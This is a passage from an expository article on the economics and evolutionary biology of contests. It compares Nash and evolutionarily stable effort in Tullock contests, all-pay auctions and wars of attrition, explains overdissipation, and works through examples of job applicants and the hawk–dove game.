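# Overspending in contests and wars of attrition under evolutionary selection

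## Contests, wasted effort and two ways of predicting it

In economics and biology, a contest is a competition in which every participant spends effort it cannot recover, whether or not it wins the prize. For example, five applicants shortlisted for a job may all give up evenings to read about the employer and rehearse answers, but only one gets the job. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, the losing bidders keep their money.

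Lawsuits, election campaigns and wars have the same structure. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, lists investing in weapons, hiring lawyers and bribing judges among the ways people fight over property instead of trading it. Biologists had the idea before economists did. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, points to the ecologist Nicholson, who in 1954 distinguished contest competition, where the successful animals get all they need and the rest go without, from scramble competition, where every animal gets a share that shrinks as the population grows.

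Economists began studying contests because so much of the effort in them produces nothing. For example, rehearsing for an interview does not create a second job. They first studied monopolies, import quotas and other privileges that governments grant. The profit from such a privilege is called a "rent", so lobbying for it became known as "rent-seeking". Much of the literature still uses "rent" for any prize.

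One way to predict how much effort contestants will spend is to ask what each would do after calculating its own best interest. Another is to suppose that more successful ways of competing replace less successful ones, and to ask which would last. The two methods give the same answer when the population is very large. In a small population their answers can differ, and the second method can then predict that the contestants together spend more than the prize is worth.

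### Three sets of rules

V is the value of the prize, n is the number of players, and xᵢ is the effort of player i, measured in the same units as the prize. If the job is worth 100 hours of work to each applicant, V = 100 and effort is measured in hours.

In a **Tullock contest**, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, effort buys a chance of winning. Player i wins with probability

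pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

and so expects a payoff of pᵢV − xᵢ. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each hour of effort buys one ticket, and an applicant who prepares twice as long as her only rival wins two times in three. At r = 2 the same lead wins four times in five. At r = ½ it wins only about 59% of the time, because luck, or the interviewer's mood, counts for more.

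In an **all-pay auction**, the highest bidder is certain to win, and everyone pays their own bid. A Tullock contest approaches this as r grows, because in the limit even the smallest lead in spending guarantees a win.

In a **war of attrition**, whoever persists longest wins, and everyone still competing keeps spending resources until the last rival quits. The usual example is two animals displaying at each other over a territory. Another is two firms that both lose money in a market with room for one. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, explain that the last rival to drop out determines how much the winner spends, whereas a bidder in an all-pay auction pays its whole bid even if half would have been enough.

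### What calculating contestants spend

The standard tool for the first method is the Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. For the Tullock contest it takes one step to find. Suppose all n players spend the same amount x. A little more effort by one of them raises its chance of winning at the rate r(n−1)/(n²x). It will want to stop where that gain, multiplied by V, just equals the cost of the extra effort. Solving for x gives the Nash effort

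x* = (n−1)rV/n²

and total spending of (n−1)rV/n.

With r = 1 and a job worth 100 hours, two applicants prepare for 25 hours each, for a total of 50. Five applicants prepare for 16 hours each, for a total of 80, and ten prepare for 9 hours each, for a total of 90. As the number of applicants grows, each person prepares less, but the total rises towards 100.

Total spending as a share of the prize is called dissipation, so in these three cases it is 50%, 80% and 90%. Economists care about dissipation because it measures how much of the prize's value the contest destroys, at least where the effort has no other use. Early writers on rent-seeking tended to assume that it was 100%. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1999) trace what came after. By their account, Richard Posner's 1975 argument relied on free entry: if the people already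 lobbying for a monopoly spent less than it was worth, they would expect a profit, which would attract more lobbyists until no profit remained.

Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a reprint of his 1980 paper, objected that this is not necessarily true, because average cost and marginal cost can differ. In the example of the two applicants, the last hour each puts in improves their odds by exactly enough to be worth one hour. But all 25 hours together give each applicant an even chance of a prize worth 100, a return of two for one. Because the earlier hours return more than the last one, each applicant has an expected gain of 25.

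The formulas for x* and for total spending hold only while r is no greater than n/(n−1), which is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five. At that limit, total spending equals V. For a larger r, the formula gives a total above V, and Tullock concluded that contestants would spend more than the prize was worth. He later wrote that the result had astonished him. By his account, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the paper on the ground that a competitive market could not behave that way.

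The journal was right about the equilibrium, though perhaps not about the paper. With two players and r = 3, the formula gives 75 hours of preparation for each applicant. Each would then have an even chance of winning 100 and an expected loss of 25, and either could do better by not preparing at all. The same reasoning applies to every contest in which players are free to spend nothing. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008) points out that if expected total spending exceeded V, at least one contestant would have a negative payoff and would gain by bidding zero. So if calculating players care only about their own payoff, their expected total spending cannot exceed V.

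### Overspending on average and overspending by chance

The ceiling applies to expected spending, so actual spending can still exceed it. In the all-pay auction, for example, no fixed pair of bids can be an equilibrium. If two bidders tie, either gains by adding a penny, and if one is ahead, she gains by cutting her bid until it barely beats the other. Hillman and Samet showed that the bidders must therefore choose at random. When there are two, each is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and V.

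Each bid then averages V/2, so the two together average V. Dissipation is therefore complete in expectation, and Hillman and Samet prove that this holds for any number of bidders, without Posner's assumption of free entry. Dissipation is incomplete if the bidders dislike risk or the rules set a minimum bid. The total also varies from one auction to the next. Two bidders might spend 1.6V between them when both happen to draw high numbers, and 0.3V another time. Baye and colleagues calculated that the total exceeds the prize in half of all two-player auctions, and that this share approaches 44% as the number of bidders grows without limit.

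Someone who looked only at those auctions afterwards would correctly report gross waste in each. But none of the bidders made a mistake, and a bidder who played the same auction many times would break even. Something similar happens when players do not know how many rivals they face and more turn up than usual. Here *overdissipation* means *expected* total spending above the value of the prize, so that the word marks a departure from ordinary self-interest. The half of all-pay auctions in which total spending exceeds V do not count, because the expected total is exactly V.

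The same ceiling applies to the war of attrition. Hillman and Samet note that its expected dissipation is also complete when the rivals are alike and value the prize equally. However, a single contestant can spend more than V, which never happens in their all-pay auction because no sensible bidder offers more than the prize is worth.

### What survives selection

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a way to predict how animals fight without assuming that they calculate the return on their effort. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. An individual that tries the alternative is called a "mutant", though the process need not involve genes. Leininger stresses that behaviour can spread through learning and imitation as well as through reproduction. The theory requires only that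 behaviour with higher payoffs becomes more common.

In a very large population the test has two parts. Let E(A, B) stand for the payoff from using strategy A against an opponent who uses B. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T,

- E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or
- the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T).

While mutants are rare, nearly everyone they meet uses S, so the first comparison usually decides the outcome. If it is a tie, the second comparison decides, based on the few encounters in which the opponent is a mutant.

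The best-known application is the hawk–dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its payoff by C. A dove only displays, and runs if the other animal attacks. When two hawks or two doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, and the loser is injured only if they are hawks.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
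| Payoff to a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | V/2 |

If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, hawks do better against either opponent and take over. The interesting case is C greater than V. A population of doves is then easy prey for a single hawk, which collects V at every meeting. A population of hawks is no more stable, since its members lose on average while a lone dove walks away with zero. The population settles where both types earn the same. If p is the share of hawks, that means

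p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. With a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100, 40% of the animals are hawks, and hawks and doves both earn 12 per encounter. If hawks become more common than that they do worse than doves, and if they become rarer they do better, so the share returns to 40%. (A population in which every animal plays hawk 40% of the time, at random, comes to the same thing, and that random rule is the ESS in the strict sense.)

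Every animal would do better in a population of only doves, where the average payoff is 20. Fighting reduces the average payoff by 8 per animal, or 16 per encounter, out of a prize of 40. Dissipation is therefore also 40%. In this game it always equals V/C when C is greater than V, so the waste under selection can be large but never exceeds the prize.

This result holds beyond the example. The first part of the ESS test requires S to be at least as good a reply to itself as any other strategy is, which is the Nash condition. Every ESS of a very large population is therefore a Nash equilibrium, so the Nash ceiling applies to it. The same is true in the war of attrition, where the stable strategy is a random waiting time. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, point out that the original definition implicitly assumes an infinite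 population, and that the link to Nash equilibrium can break in finite populations. It does break in Tullock contests with finite populations.

The example of the two applicants, who each prepare for 25 hours and expect a gain of 25, shows why. If one of them, the mutant, prepares for 30 hours instead, her chance of getting the job rises to about 55%. But the extra hours slightly outweigh the benefit of better odds, and her expected payoff falls to about 24.5, so a calculating player would not prepare the extra hours. Her rival still prepares for 25 hours, but his chance falls to about 45% and his expected payoff to about 20.5.

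Whether her habit spreads depends on the size of the population. In a population of a million, nearly everyone else prepares for 25 hours against a rival who does the same, and earns 25. The mutant earns less than that, so her habit dies out. If she and her rival are the whole population, her habit spreads because she earns four hours more than he does. A mutant in a large population has to raise her own payoff to succeed, but in a small one her effect on the others' payoffs also matters, so she only has to gain more or lose less than they do. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer defined the ESS for finite populations to take account of this effect. Under his definition, the stable effort in a Tullock contest is higher than the Nash effort.

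Biologists call behaviour like the mutant's spite, because it imposes a larger loss on rivals than on the individual herself. She gave up about half an hour's worth of payoff and reduced the other applicant's payoff by four and a half hours' worth. The term describes what the behaviour achieves under selection, and nobody has to intend the harm. An applicant who prepares for 30 hours because last year's winner did is spiteful in this sense, even if she wishes her rival well.

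## How selection on relative payoff raises effort in a Tullock contest

The applicant who prepared for 30 hours instead of 25 gained on her rival because the two were the whole population. Selection rewards harm to rivals most when, as here, the N players among whom strategies spread are also the n players in the contest. In a larger population, a mutant must also outdo players it never meets and so cannot harm.

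### Schaffer's test for a small population

The original ESS assumes that mutants are a vanishingly small share of the population, but among five players a single mutant is already a fifth. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, therefore generalised the test. Suppose everyone spends x, and then one player switches to y. Let M be the mutant's payoff after the switch, and R the payoff of each player who still spends x. The effort x is stable if

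M < R for every y other than x.

Schaffer's test compares two payoffs from the same contest, both earned after the switch. A calculating player would instead compare M with what it earned before the switch. A mutant can therefore die out even though switching raised its payoff. The 30-hour habit could likewise spread even though it left the applicant worse off.

The difference M − R is the mutant's relative payoff. It is zero when y equals x, because then nobody has deviated. So x is stable if the relative payoff peaks at y = x. Leininger notes that this makes the ESS the Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which every player tries to beat the average of the others, so players in a stable population behave as if they were playing that game.

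Relative payoffs always sum to zero, however much everyone spends, and waste that falls equally on everyone doesn't affect which strategy spreads. If two applicants each cut their preparation from 50 hours to 1, both would be 49 hours better off, but neither would gain on the other.

Schaffer called the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks. A year later, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, he showed that when firms have market power, the survivors need not be those that maximise profit. Economists had often followed Milton Friedman in assuming that the two groups were roughly the same. A firm that gives up some profit can outlast profit-maximising competitors if its behaviour reduces their profits by more than its own.

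### From the test to the amount spent

In a Tullock contest with one mutant spending y and n − 1 players spending x, the relative payoff is

M − R = V(yʳ − xʳ)/(yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ) − (y − x)

The first term is the mutant's lead in expected winnings, and the second is the extra effort it paid for that lead. When y equals x, a little more effort raises the first term at the rate rV/(nx) and the second at the rate 1. The relative payoff can have its peak there only if the two rates are equal, which gives the stable effort

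x = rV/n

and total spending of rV.

The rate rV/(nx) has two parts. One is the mutant's own gain, r(n−1)V/(n²x), which is all that a calculating player takes into account. The other is the loss to each rival, rV/(n²x). Adding the second part raises the stable effort to n/(n−1) times the Nash effort. It doubles the effort of two players but adds only a ninth to the effort of ten. For a job worth 100 hours and r = 1, the two predictions are:

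| Applicants | Nash effort, each | Stable effort, each | Nash total | Stable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raffle shows why the stable total does not depend on the number of applicants. Each new ticket brings its buyer an average ticket's share of the prize but makes every existing ticket slightly less valuable. A self-interested buyer takes into account the loss in value of her own tickets, so she stops early. With one rival, she owns half the tickets and bears half the loss, but among ten players she bears only a tenth, so total Nash spending rises with the number of players.

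Each extra ticket lowers the value of all tickets, but a buyer who only wants to stay ahead can ignore this loss because it affects the average rival's tickets as much as her own. She keeps buying until an average ticket is worth what it costs. When r = 1, the players have by then spent the full value of the prize, V, between them. Posner's argument gave the same total but needed free entry, while selection on relative payoff leads to it even if no new contestants arrive. For other values of r, an extra unit of effort yields r times as many tickets as an average unit, so total spending is rV.

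Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2001), in *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking*, had announced an "overdissipation law" for contests under selection. The formula rV/n comes from the same three economists, in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (2003), which also appeared as a journal article in 2004. Their result divides contests into three cases:

- If r is below 1, the players spend less than the prize is worth. At r = ½, two applicants prepare for 25 hours each, a total of 50, and each expects to gain 25.
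- If r is exactly 1, they spend all of it. Each prepares for 50 hours and expects to gain nothing.
- If r is above 1, they spend more. At r = 1.2, each prepares for 60 hours, a total of 120, and each expects to lose 10.

Calculating players would spend less in every case. At r = 1.2 the Nash effort is 30 hours each, for a total of 60.

The number of players still limits total spending, because the formula holds only up to r = n/(n−1), the same limit as for the Nash formula. Total spending can therefore reach 200% of the prize with two players, 125% with five and about 111% with ten. Overspending is largest when there are few players and the prize goes fairly reliably to whoever spends more.

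### Two applicants, one job

At r = 1, the two applicants each prepare for the Nash 25 hours and expect to gain 25. If one of them prepares for 45 instead, her chance of getting the job rises to 45/70, or about 64%, but her expected payoff falls to 19.3. Her rival's falls to 10.7. Her habit spreads because selection acts on relative payoff, and she loses only 5.7 hours while he loses 14.3.

With two players, r = 1 and V = 100, the relative payoff simplifies to

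M − R = (y − x)(100 − x − y)/(x + y)

so whoever prepares longer comes out ahead as long as the two of them together spend less than 100 hours. Once they spend more than 100, whoever prepares less comes out ahead. Against a rival on 25 hours, any effort between 25 and 75 succeeds. Against a rival on 45, the range has shrunk to between 45 and 55. At 50 it closes altogether, because the relative payoff becomes

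M − R = −(y − 50)²/(y + 50)

which is negative for every y except 50.

A mutant who then prepares for 60 hours expects to lose 5.5, while her rival, still on 50, expects to lose 4.5, so she falls behind. If she goes back to 25 hours, she expects to gain 8.3, compared with nothing at 50, but her rival now expects to gain 16.7. Even with her best reply, about 21 hours, she expects to gain only 8.6 and he expects 20.7, so anyone choosing which of the two to copy would copy him.

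Players who reduce their effort together also earn less than those who don't. Suppose that five applicants each prepare for 20 hours, the stable effort, and four of them agree to cut back to 10. Each of the four expects to gain 6.7, while the fifth, who stays at 20, expects to gain 13.3. Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, proves that whenever r is below n/(n−1), players who keep to rV/n earn more than any number of others who switch together to some other effort. Hehenkamp and colleagues likewise describe the stable behaviour as robust "in a strong sense". Only an agreement that binds everyone avoids the problem, because then nobody is left to benefit from the others' restraint.

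### Why quitting does not spread

When r is above 1, every player at the stable effort expects a loss, even though each could avoid it by spending nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, that option keeps expected total spending at or below V.

Suppose that one player does quit. It earns zero. The other n − 1 players now have the prize to themselves, and each of them expects

V/(n−1) − rV/n

which is positive as long as r is below n/(n−1). For example, with five applicants and r = 1.2, each prepares for 24 hours, has a one-in-five chance of a job worth 100, and expects to lose 4. If one of them stays at home, she saves herself that loss. But the remaining four now each have a one-in-four chance, worth 25 hours, for the same 24 hours of work. They expect to gain 1, so the one who quit has done better than before and is still in last place.

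At r = 1.25, the stable effort is 25 hours, and the quitter and the other four all earn zero. Because quitting ties with the stable effort at this limit, Sano requires r to be strictly below it. Above the limit, quitting does better. At r = 1.5, for example, the formula gives 30 hours each, and the four who stay would lose 5 each while the quitter loses nothing, so no fixed effort is stable.

The calculation shows that quitting would not spread if players copied those with the highest payoffs. Sano doubts that contestants would behave like that. He argues that even people with little information would know that spending nothing guarantees them zero, so copying the "most successful" rival makes little sense when that rival is also losing. This objection applies only when r is above 1, because only then does spending exceed the prize and players expect a loss. Whether overspending lasts in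 those contests depends on how strategies spread, for instance on whether players imitate each other and how they judge success if they do.

### A prize that the losers pay for

Leininger (2003), in *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests*, showed that the ESS of a contest always differs from its Nash equilibrium. He also found that rational, self-interested players would choose the ESS effort in a different contest, one where the losers pay for the prize. Suppose five industries lobby for a subsidy worth 100, which the government funds by taxing the four losers. The winner gains 100 and each loser pays 25. Economists call this a transfer contest. Leininger gives protectionist policies as an example, and Gu and colleagues add welfare policies funded by taxes on the losing side.

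A player who wins with probability p in a transfer contest expects

pV − (1 − p)V/(n−1) − x

Rearranging the terms gives

p × nV/(n−1) − x − V/(n−1)

The last term is the same whatever the player does, so it does not affect effort. The rest is the payoff of an ordinary contest for a larger prize, nV/(n−1), which Leininger calls the transfer value. For the five industries it is 125, the difference between gaining 100 and losing 25. Replacing V with nV/(n−1) in the Nash formula gives an effort of rV/n, which is the stable effort of the original contest.

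The match is exact because a player who tries to beat the average subtracts 1/(n−1) of its rivals' combined payoff from its own. The player cannot control what its rivals spend and can affect only how much of the prize they expect to win, which is (1 − p)V in total. Subtracting 1/(n−1) of that amount has the same effect as the tax.

In a transfer contest, an industry can lose less by continuing to lobby at a loss than by quitting. An industry that stops lobbying still pays its 25 in tax. If it lobbies like the others at r = 1.2, the subsidy and the tax cancel out on average, so it loses only the 24 it spends. When r is 1.25, effort reaches 25 and quitting becomes just as good. Comparing the quitter with the players who stayed gave the same limit.

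In his 2019 paper Leininger went further and argued that talk of overdissipation had been "somewhat contrived". He says all contests in nature are transfer contests, because no prize comes from outside and whatever the winner takes leaves less for everyone else. He therefore argues that total spending should be compared with nV/(n−1), and by that standard overdissipation never occurs. For fixed efforts, this follows because total spending is rV and r cannot exceed n/(n−1). He shows that the bound also holds for larger r, where players choose their effort at random.

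The mathematics is right, but it doesn't change the amount spent. Two applicants at r = 1.2 still prepare for 120 hours between them, which is 120% of the prize and 60% of its transfer value of 200. Calculating players would also dissipate 60% in the ordinary contest, where they prepare for 60 hours in total and the job is worth 100. In general, dividing total effort, rV, by the transfer value, nV/(n−1), gives r(n−1)/n, the Nash rate of dissipation. Leininger's theorem is therefore the Nash ceiling applied to a larger prize.

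The theorem does change the explanation of the spending. Effort that looks self-defeating in a contest for 100 is sensible if a player stands to lose 100 as well as to gain it. Leininger interprets this effort as insurance against expropriation. But the transfer value measures how much winning matters to one contestant, not an amount of resources that exists. If two industries compete for a subsidy of 100 that the loser must finance, only 100 changes hands, so the way to measure the waste is still to compare the 120 spent with that 100.

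The claim about nature is weakest where the winner takes something that nobody yet had. If a fixed stock of territory feeds the whole population, one animal's gain leaves less for the rest. But an employer pays for a job, and the unsuccessful applicants lose only the hours they spent applying. Leininger also assigns nobody a prior right to the common stock, so it is hard to say that the losers have lost a share of it rather than merely failed to gain one. The disagreement matters most for small groups, since with 100 players the transfer value of a prize of 100 is only about 101.

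### Strategies that no opponent can outdo

Neither of the two applicants at 50 hours can end up with the lower payoff, whatever the other does, though the ESS test does not explicitly require this. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if no opponent can earn more than the player who uses it. They prove that in every two-player game with a finite list of basic moves, at least one player has such a strategy, and both do if the game is symmetric. The strategy may involve choosing moves at random.

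In the hawk–dove game, playing hawk is the insuperable strategy however harmful an injury is, because a hawk ties with another hawk and beats a dove. In a very large population, only 30% of the animals would be hawks if the prize adds 3 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. Chalub and Souza calculated that when payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, a single hawk is more likely to take over than by chance alone in populations of up to 13, and less likely in larger ones.

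Staying ahead of a rival can lower a player's own payoff much more than it does in a Tullock contest. In one of their examples, two players earn 2 each if both choose A and 8 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, A earns 5 and B earns 4. A player who maximises their own payoff chooses B, which earns more against either move. But A is the insuperable strategy, because it earns more than B when the two meet. In a population of two, selection favours A, so both players earn 2 instead of the 8 they would earn if both chose B.

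Part of this was already known for symmetric games. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, worked out when a two-player game has a non-random strategy that never earns its user less than the opponent, and listed rent-seeking among their applications. Such a strategy exists unless the relative payoffs have the structure of rock-paper-scissors, in which every move loses to some other move. Chalub and Souza's theorem also covers games in which the two players have different options, and it handles the rock-paper-scissors cases by allowing random strategies.

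Their results for more than two players are limited, but one of them shows the same effect outside contests. Each member of a group can pay one unit into a common fund, which is then multiplied and shared equally. If the multiplier is larger than the group, everyone who contributes gets back more than they put in, so a calculating player contributes. But anyone who does not contribute ends up one unit ahead of those who do, so selection on relative payoff favours not contributing.

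Chalub and Souza describe the evidence linking aggression to population size in real populations as scarce. They also note that members of small populations are often close relatives, and that relatedness tends to go with less aggression, which may offset the advantage of harming rivals.

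## How the comparison group and uncertain entry change the waste

So far the two applicants have been either the whole population or one pair among a million. Most contests fall in between. For example, four graduates in a small town might compete for two jobs, with two applying for each, and all four might hear afterwards how the others prepared and who was hired. Here n = 2, because two players meet in each contest, and N = 4, because four players learn from each other's results.

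The mutant who prepared for 30 hours instead of 25 lowered her rival's payoff by ten times as much as her own. For her habit to spread in a population of N, her payoff has to be higher than the average of the other N − 1 players, and only one of them has lost anything. His loss lowers that average by more than she lost only if there are fewer than ten others. Her habit therefore spreads in a population of ten or fewer, has no advantage or disadvantage at eleven, and dies out in larger ones.

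### The stable effort for any n and N

Let p be the mutant's chance of winning and y its effort, so that it expects pV − y. Its rivals in the same contest expect to win (1 − p)V between them, and the mutant has no effect on anybody else. Subtracting the average payoff of the other N − 1 players gives

pV − y − (1 − p)V/(N−1) + terms that do not depend on y

which rearranges to

p × NV/(N−1) − y + a constant.

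Selection therefore acts as if the prize were NV/(N−1), which is the transfer value if the whole population meets in one contest. Putting this larger prize into the Nash formula gives the stable effort

x = (n−1)/n² × N/(N−1) × rV

Leininger credits this formula to Hehenkamp and colleagues, who proved that it holds for r up to n/(n−1), the same limit as before. If everyone in the population meets in one contest, N equals n and the effort is rV/n. As N grows, it falls towards the Nash effort. For two applicants and a job worth 100 hours:

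| Population (N) | Effort each, r = 1 | Total, r = 1 | r above which the total exceeds 100 | Highest total, at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1.5 | 133.3 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 1.8 | 111.1 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 101.0 |
| Very large | 25 | 50 | none | 100 |

Overdissipation can still occur in any finite population, but only if r is above n/(n−1) × (1 − 1/N). The formula applies only up to r = n/(n−1), so the range of r that produces overdissipation shrinks quickly as N grows. At r = 1.2, for example, two applicants prepare for a total of 120 hours if they are the whole population, but only 80 if there are two others to learn from. Total spending can exceed the prize by at most V/(N−1).

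Total spending in a contest now also depends on the number of players in it. With N = 10 and r = 1, the total is 55.6 if players meet in pairs, 88.9 if they meet in fives and 100 if all ten meet at once. When the whole population competed in one contest, the total stayed at rV because adding players reduced the advantage of harming rivals. If N is fixed, adding players to each contest doesn't reduce that advantage, so the total rises as it does in the Nash equilibrium.

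### Rivals inside the contest and observers outside it

Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, divides the players a mutant has to beat into rivals inside its contest, whose payoffs it can reduce, and observers outside, who lose nothing but see how the mutant did and consider copying it. With n players in each contest and N in the population, the comparison gives the rivals' payoffs a weight of (n−1)/(N−1) and the observers' payoffs the rest. If four graduates compete in pairs for two jobs, the one rival counts for a third and the two observers for two thirds.

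The weight on the inside rivals, ρ, can come from something other than the number of people in each group. Whatever its source, the N that belongs in the formula is 1 + (n−1)/ρ, which Ireland calls a "virtual population size". Suppose the applicants live in a city of a million but only hear about the person who interviewed against them. Then ρ = 1 and N = 2, and at r = 1 they prepare for 50 hours each, as they would if the two of them were the whole population. If they give half the weight to that rival and half to everyone else, N is 3 and they prepare for 37.5 hours each.

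Ireland suggests several reasons why some results might count for more than others. Players may see some results more accurately, or trust some people more as examples. They may also remember what the usual strategy earned before the mutant appeared. These memories have the same effect as outside observers, because the mutant cannot reduce a payoff already received. If past results carry D times the weight of current ones, N becomes n + D(n−1). So if two applicants make up the whole population and give last year's results as much weight as this year's, they would prepare as if N were 3.

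This makes N hard to measure, because counting the contestants does not show whose results people look at before they change their behaviour. Observers also have to work out what the mutant did and whether it would work in their own contest. Ireland notes that a strategy may spread at different rates within and between contests, but his model tests only whether a strategy is stable, not how it spreads. He also considers observers who ignore a mutant that went bankrupt, and all-pay auctions, where expected spending is NV/(N−1).

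The same weights apply to firms that decide how much to produce. In a market with two firms, where a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1%, firms that maximise profit would charge twice the production cost by Ireland's formula. If the four firms in two such markets learn from each other, the price falls to one and a half times the cost. If the two firms in each market learn only from each other, it falls to the cost. The small comparison group that makes the applicants waste their evenings therefore benefits customers here by lowering prices.

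### Entry by chance

A shortlisted applicant may not know how many others the employer has invited. Gu and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of uncertainty. In their first model, each of n potential players takes part independently with the same fixed probability q. All n learn from each other, so the comparison group is again as small as possible.

If a player knew it faced i rivals, its Nash effort would be irV/(i+1)². Since it does not know, its Nash effort is the average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each number of rivals. The stable effort is n/(n−1) times that average, whatever the value of q. The multiplier does not depend on q because somebody always wins when the mutant takes part, so any increase in the mutant's chance of winning reduces the others' combined chance by the same amount.

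If five potential applicants are all certain to apply for a job worth 100 hours, and r = 1, each prepares for 20 hours, for a total of 100. If each applies with probability one half, those who apply prepare for about 25 hours each, because they will often face only one or two rivals and effort per player is higher in small contests. But on average only 2.5 people apply, so the expected total falls to about 63 hours.

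In this model, total spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1 and q is high enough. With two potential players, the expected total is q²rV. At r = 1.2, it is 120 hours if both are sure to take part, but it falls below the 100-hour prize once q is less than about 0.91. The expected total also rises with the number of potential players, whereas with certain entry it would be rV for any number.

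### Entry that costs something

In the second model, players choose how likely they are to enter, and everyone who enters pays a fixed cost c before the contest begins. A mutant can differ from the others in effort, probability of entering, or both. Gu and colleagues include entry costs in total spending and find that overdissipation can then occur at any value of r for which the earlier formulas hold, including values below 1, where returns to effort diminish.

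Suppose three applicants compete for a job worth 100 hours, r is ¾, and each must travel 15 hours to the interview. At this r, doubling preparation raises an applicant's weight in the draw by only about 68%. The stable effort is rV/n, or 25 hours each. Together the applicants spend 75 hours preparing and 45 travelling, a total of 120. Calculating players would prepare for 16.7 hours each, for a total of 95 hours including travel.

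Each applicant in the stable population spends 40 hours on a one-in-three chance of the job, and so expects to lose 6.7. If one of them stayed at home, that applicant would get 0 while the other two would expect to gain 10 each, so quitting does not spread here either. When r is below 1, total effort is (1 − r)V less than the value of the prize, and entry costs can exceed that difference before staying away becomes an advantage.

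Gu and colleagues show that everyone enters as long as

c ≤ V/(n−1) − rV/n

The right-hand side is what each of the other players would gain, before paying the entry cost, if one player stayed away. Calculating players all enter only while the cost is no more than their own expected gain from the contest. In the example they start to stay away when the cost passes 16.7 hours, but under selection everyone keeps entering until it reaches 25. Their formulas give the following results for the three applicants:

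| Entry cost | Chance of entering, Nash | Chance of entering, stable | Total spending, Nash | Total spending, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 65 | 90 |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 95 | 120 |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 99 | 150 |
| 60 | 34% | 43% | 71 | 101 |

Total spending is above 100 for entry costs between 8.3 and 60.7 hours. It peaks at 150, the transfer value that Leininger proposed as the yardstick.

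The applicants continue to make losses after overdissipation ends. Once they sometimes stay out, there is a chance that all of them do and nobody gets the job. At an entry cost of 60 hours this happens about 18% of the time, so their winnings are worth only 82 hours on average, while they spend 101. At somewhat higher entry costs, their average spending falls below the job's value of 100 hours but still exceeds their expected winnings.

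How much of this spending is waste depends on what the entry cost is. Hours spent travelling are lost, but an application fee is income for the employer. If the 15 hours' worth of entry costs were paid as a fee, only the 75 hours of preparation would be used up, which is less than the job is worth.

Outside observers reduce the excess here too. Gu and colleagues let the three potential applicants learn only from each other. If the three are instead drawn at random from a population of six, selection acts as if the job were worth 120 hours. Each then prepares for 20 hours, and the total including travel is 105 hours. In a population of twelve, the total is just under 100. So costly entry lets overdissipation occur when returns to effort diminish, but only if the comparison group is fairly small.

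Overconfidence can also cause too many contestants to enter and spend too much. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies players who overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. It finds that more overconfidence always brings in more entrants and can lead to overdissipation. A little overconfidence raises effort, while a lot of it, relative to the number of players, lowers it. These players do not need to compare their payoffs with anyone's. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, letting contestants see the results of other contests would reduce their spending only if it also corrected their beliefs, whereas selection on relative payoff predicts that seeing those results would reduce spending.

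## Overspending in all-pay auctions and wars of attrition

The formulas for the stable effort apply only up to r = n/(n−1). In more decisive contests, where r is larger, no fixed effort is stable, and contestants have to choose their effort at random. The all-pay auction, where the highest bidder is certain to win, is the simplest of these contests to analyze.

### Why bids have to be random

Hillman and Samet show that fixed bids fail with any number of bidders. A random rule also fails if it chooses one exact bid with positive probability. Suppose the prize is a job worth 100 hours. If rivals bid exactly 60 hours even one time in ten, bidding slightly more than 60 wins all those ties for almost no extra time.

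Let F(x) be the probability that a bidder spends no more than x. A bid of x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. A calculating player chooses at random only between bids that are equally good, and a bid of zero earns zero. Every bid in use must therefore earn zero:

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹V − x = 0

which gives the Nash distribution

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and V.

With two bidders, every bid up to V is equally likely. With more bidders, low bids become more common. Ten applicants prepare for 10 hours on average, but half of them prepare for less than 12 minutes. Hillman and Samet think this fits a report by the economist Robert Tollison that bids in experiments with such contests were "all over the board". They also found equilibria in which some players never bid and the rest compete as if those players did not exist, with expected total spending still equal to V.

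### What selection adds

A mutant's bid in an all-pay auction changes its rivals' chances of winning but not what they pay, just as in a Tullock contest. Selection on relative payoff therefore acts again as if the prize were NV/(N−1). Ireland derived the stable distribution,

F(x) = ((N−1)x/(NV))^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and NV/(N−1),

and from it an expected total of NV/(N−1).

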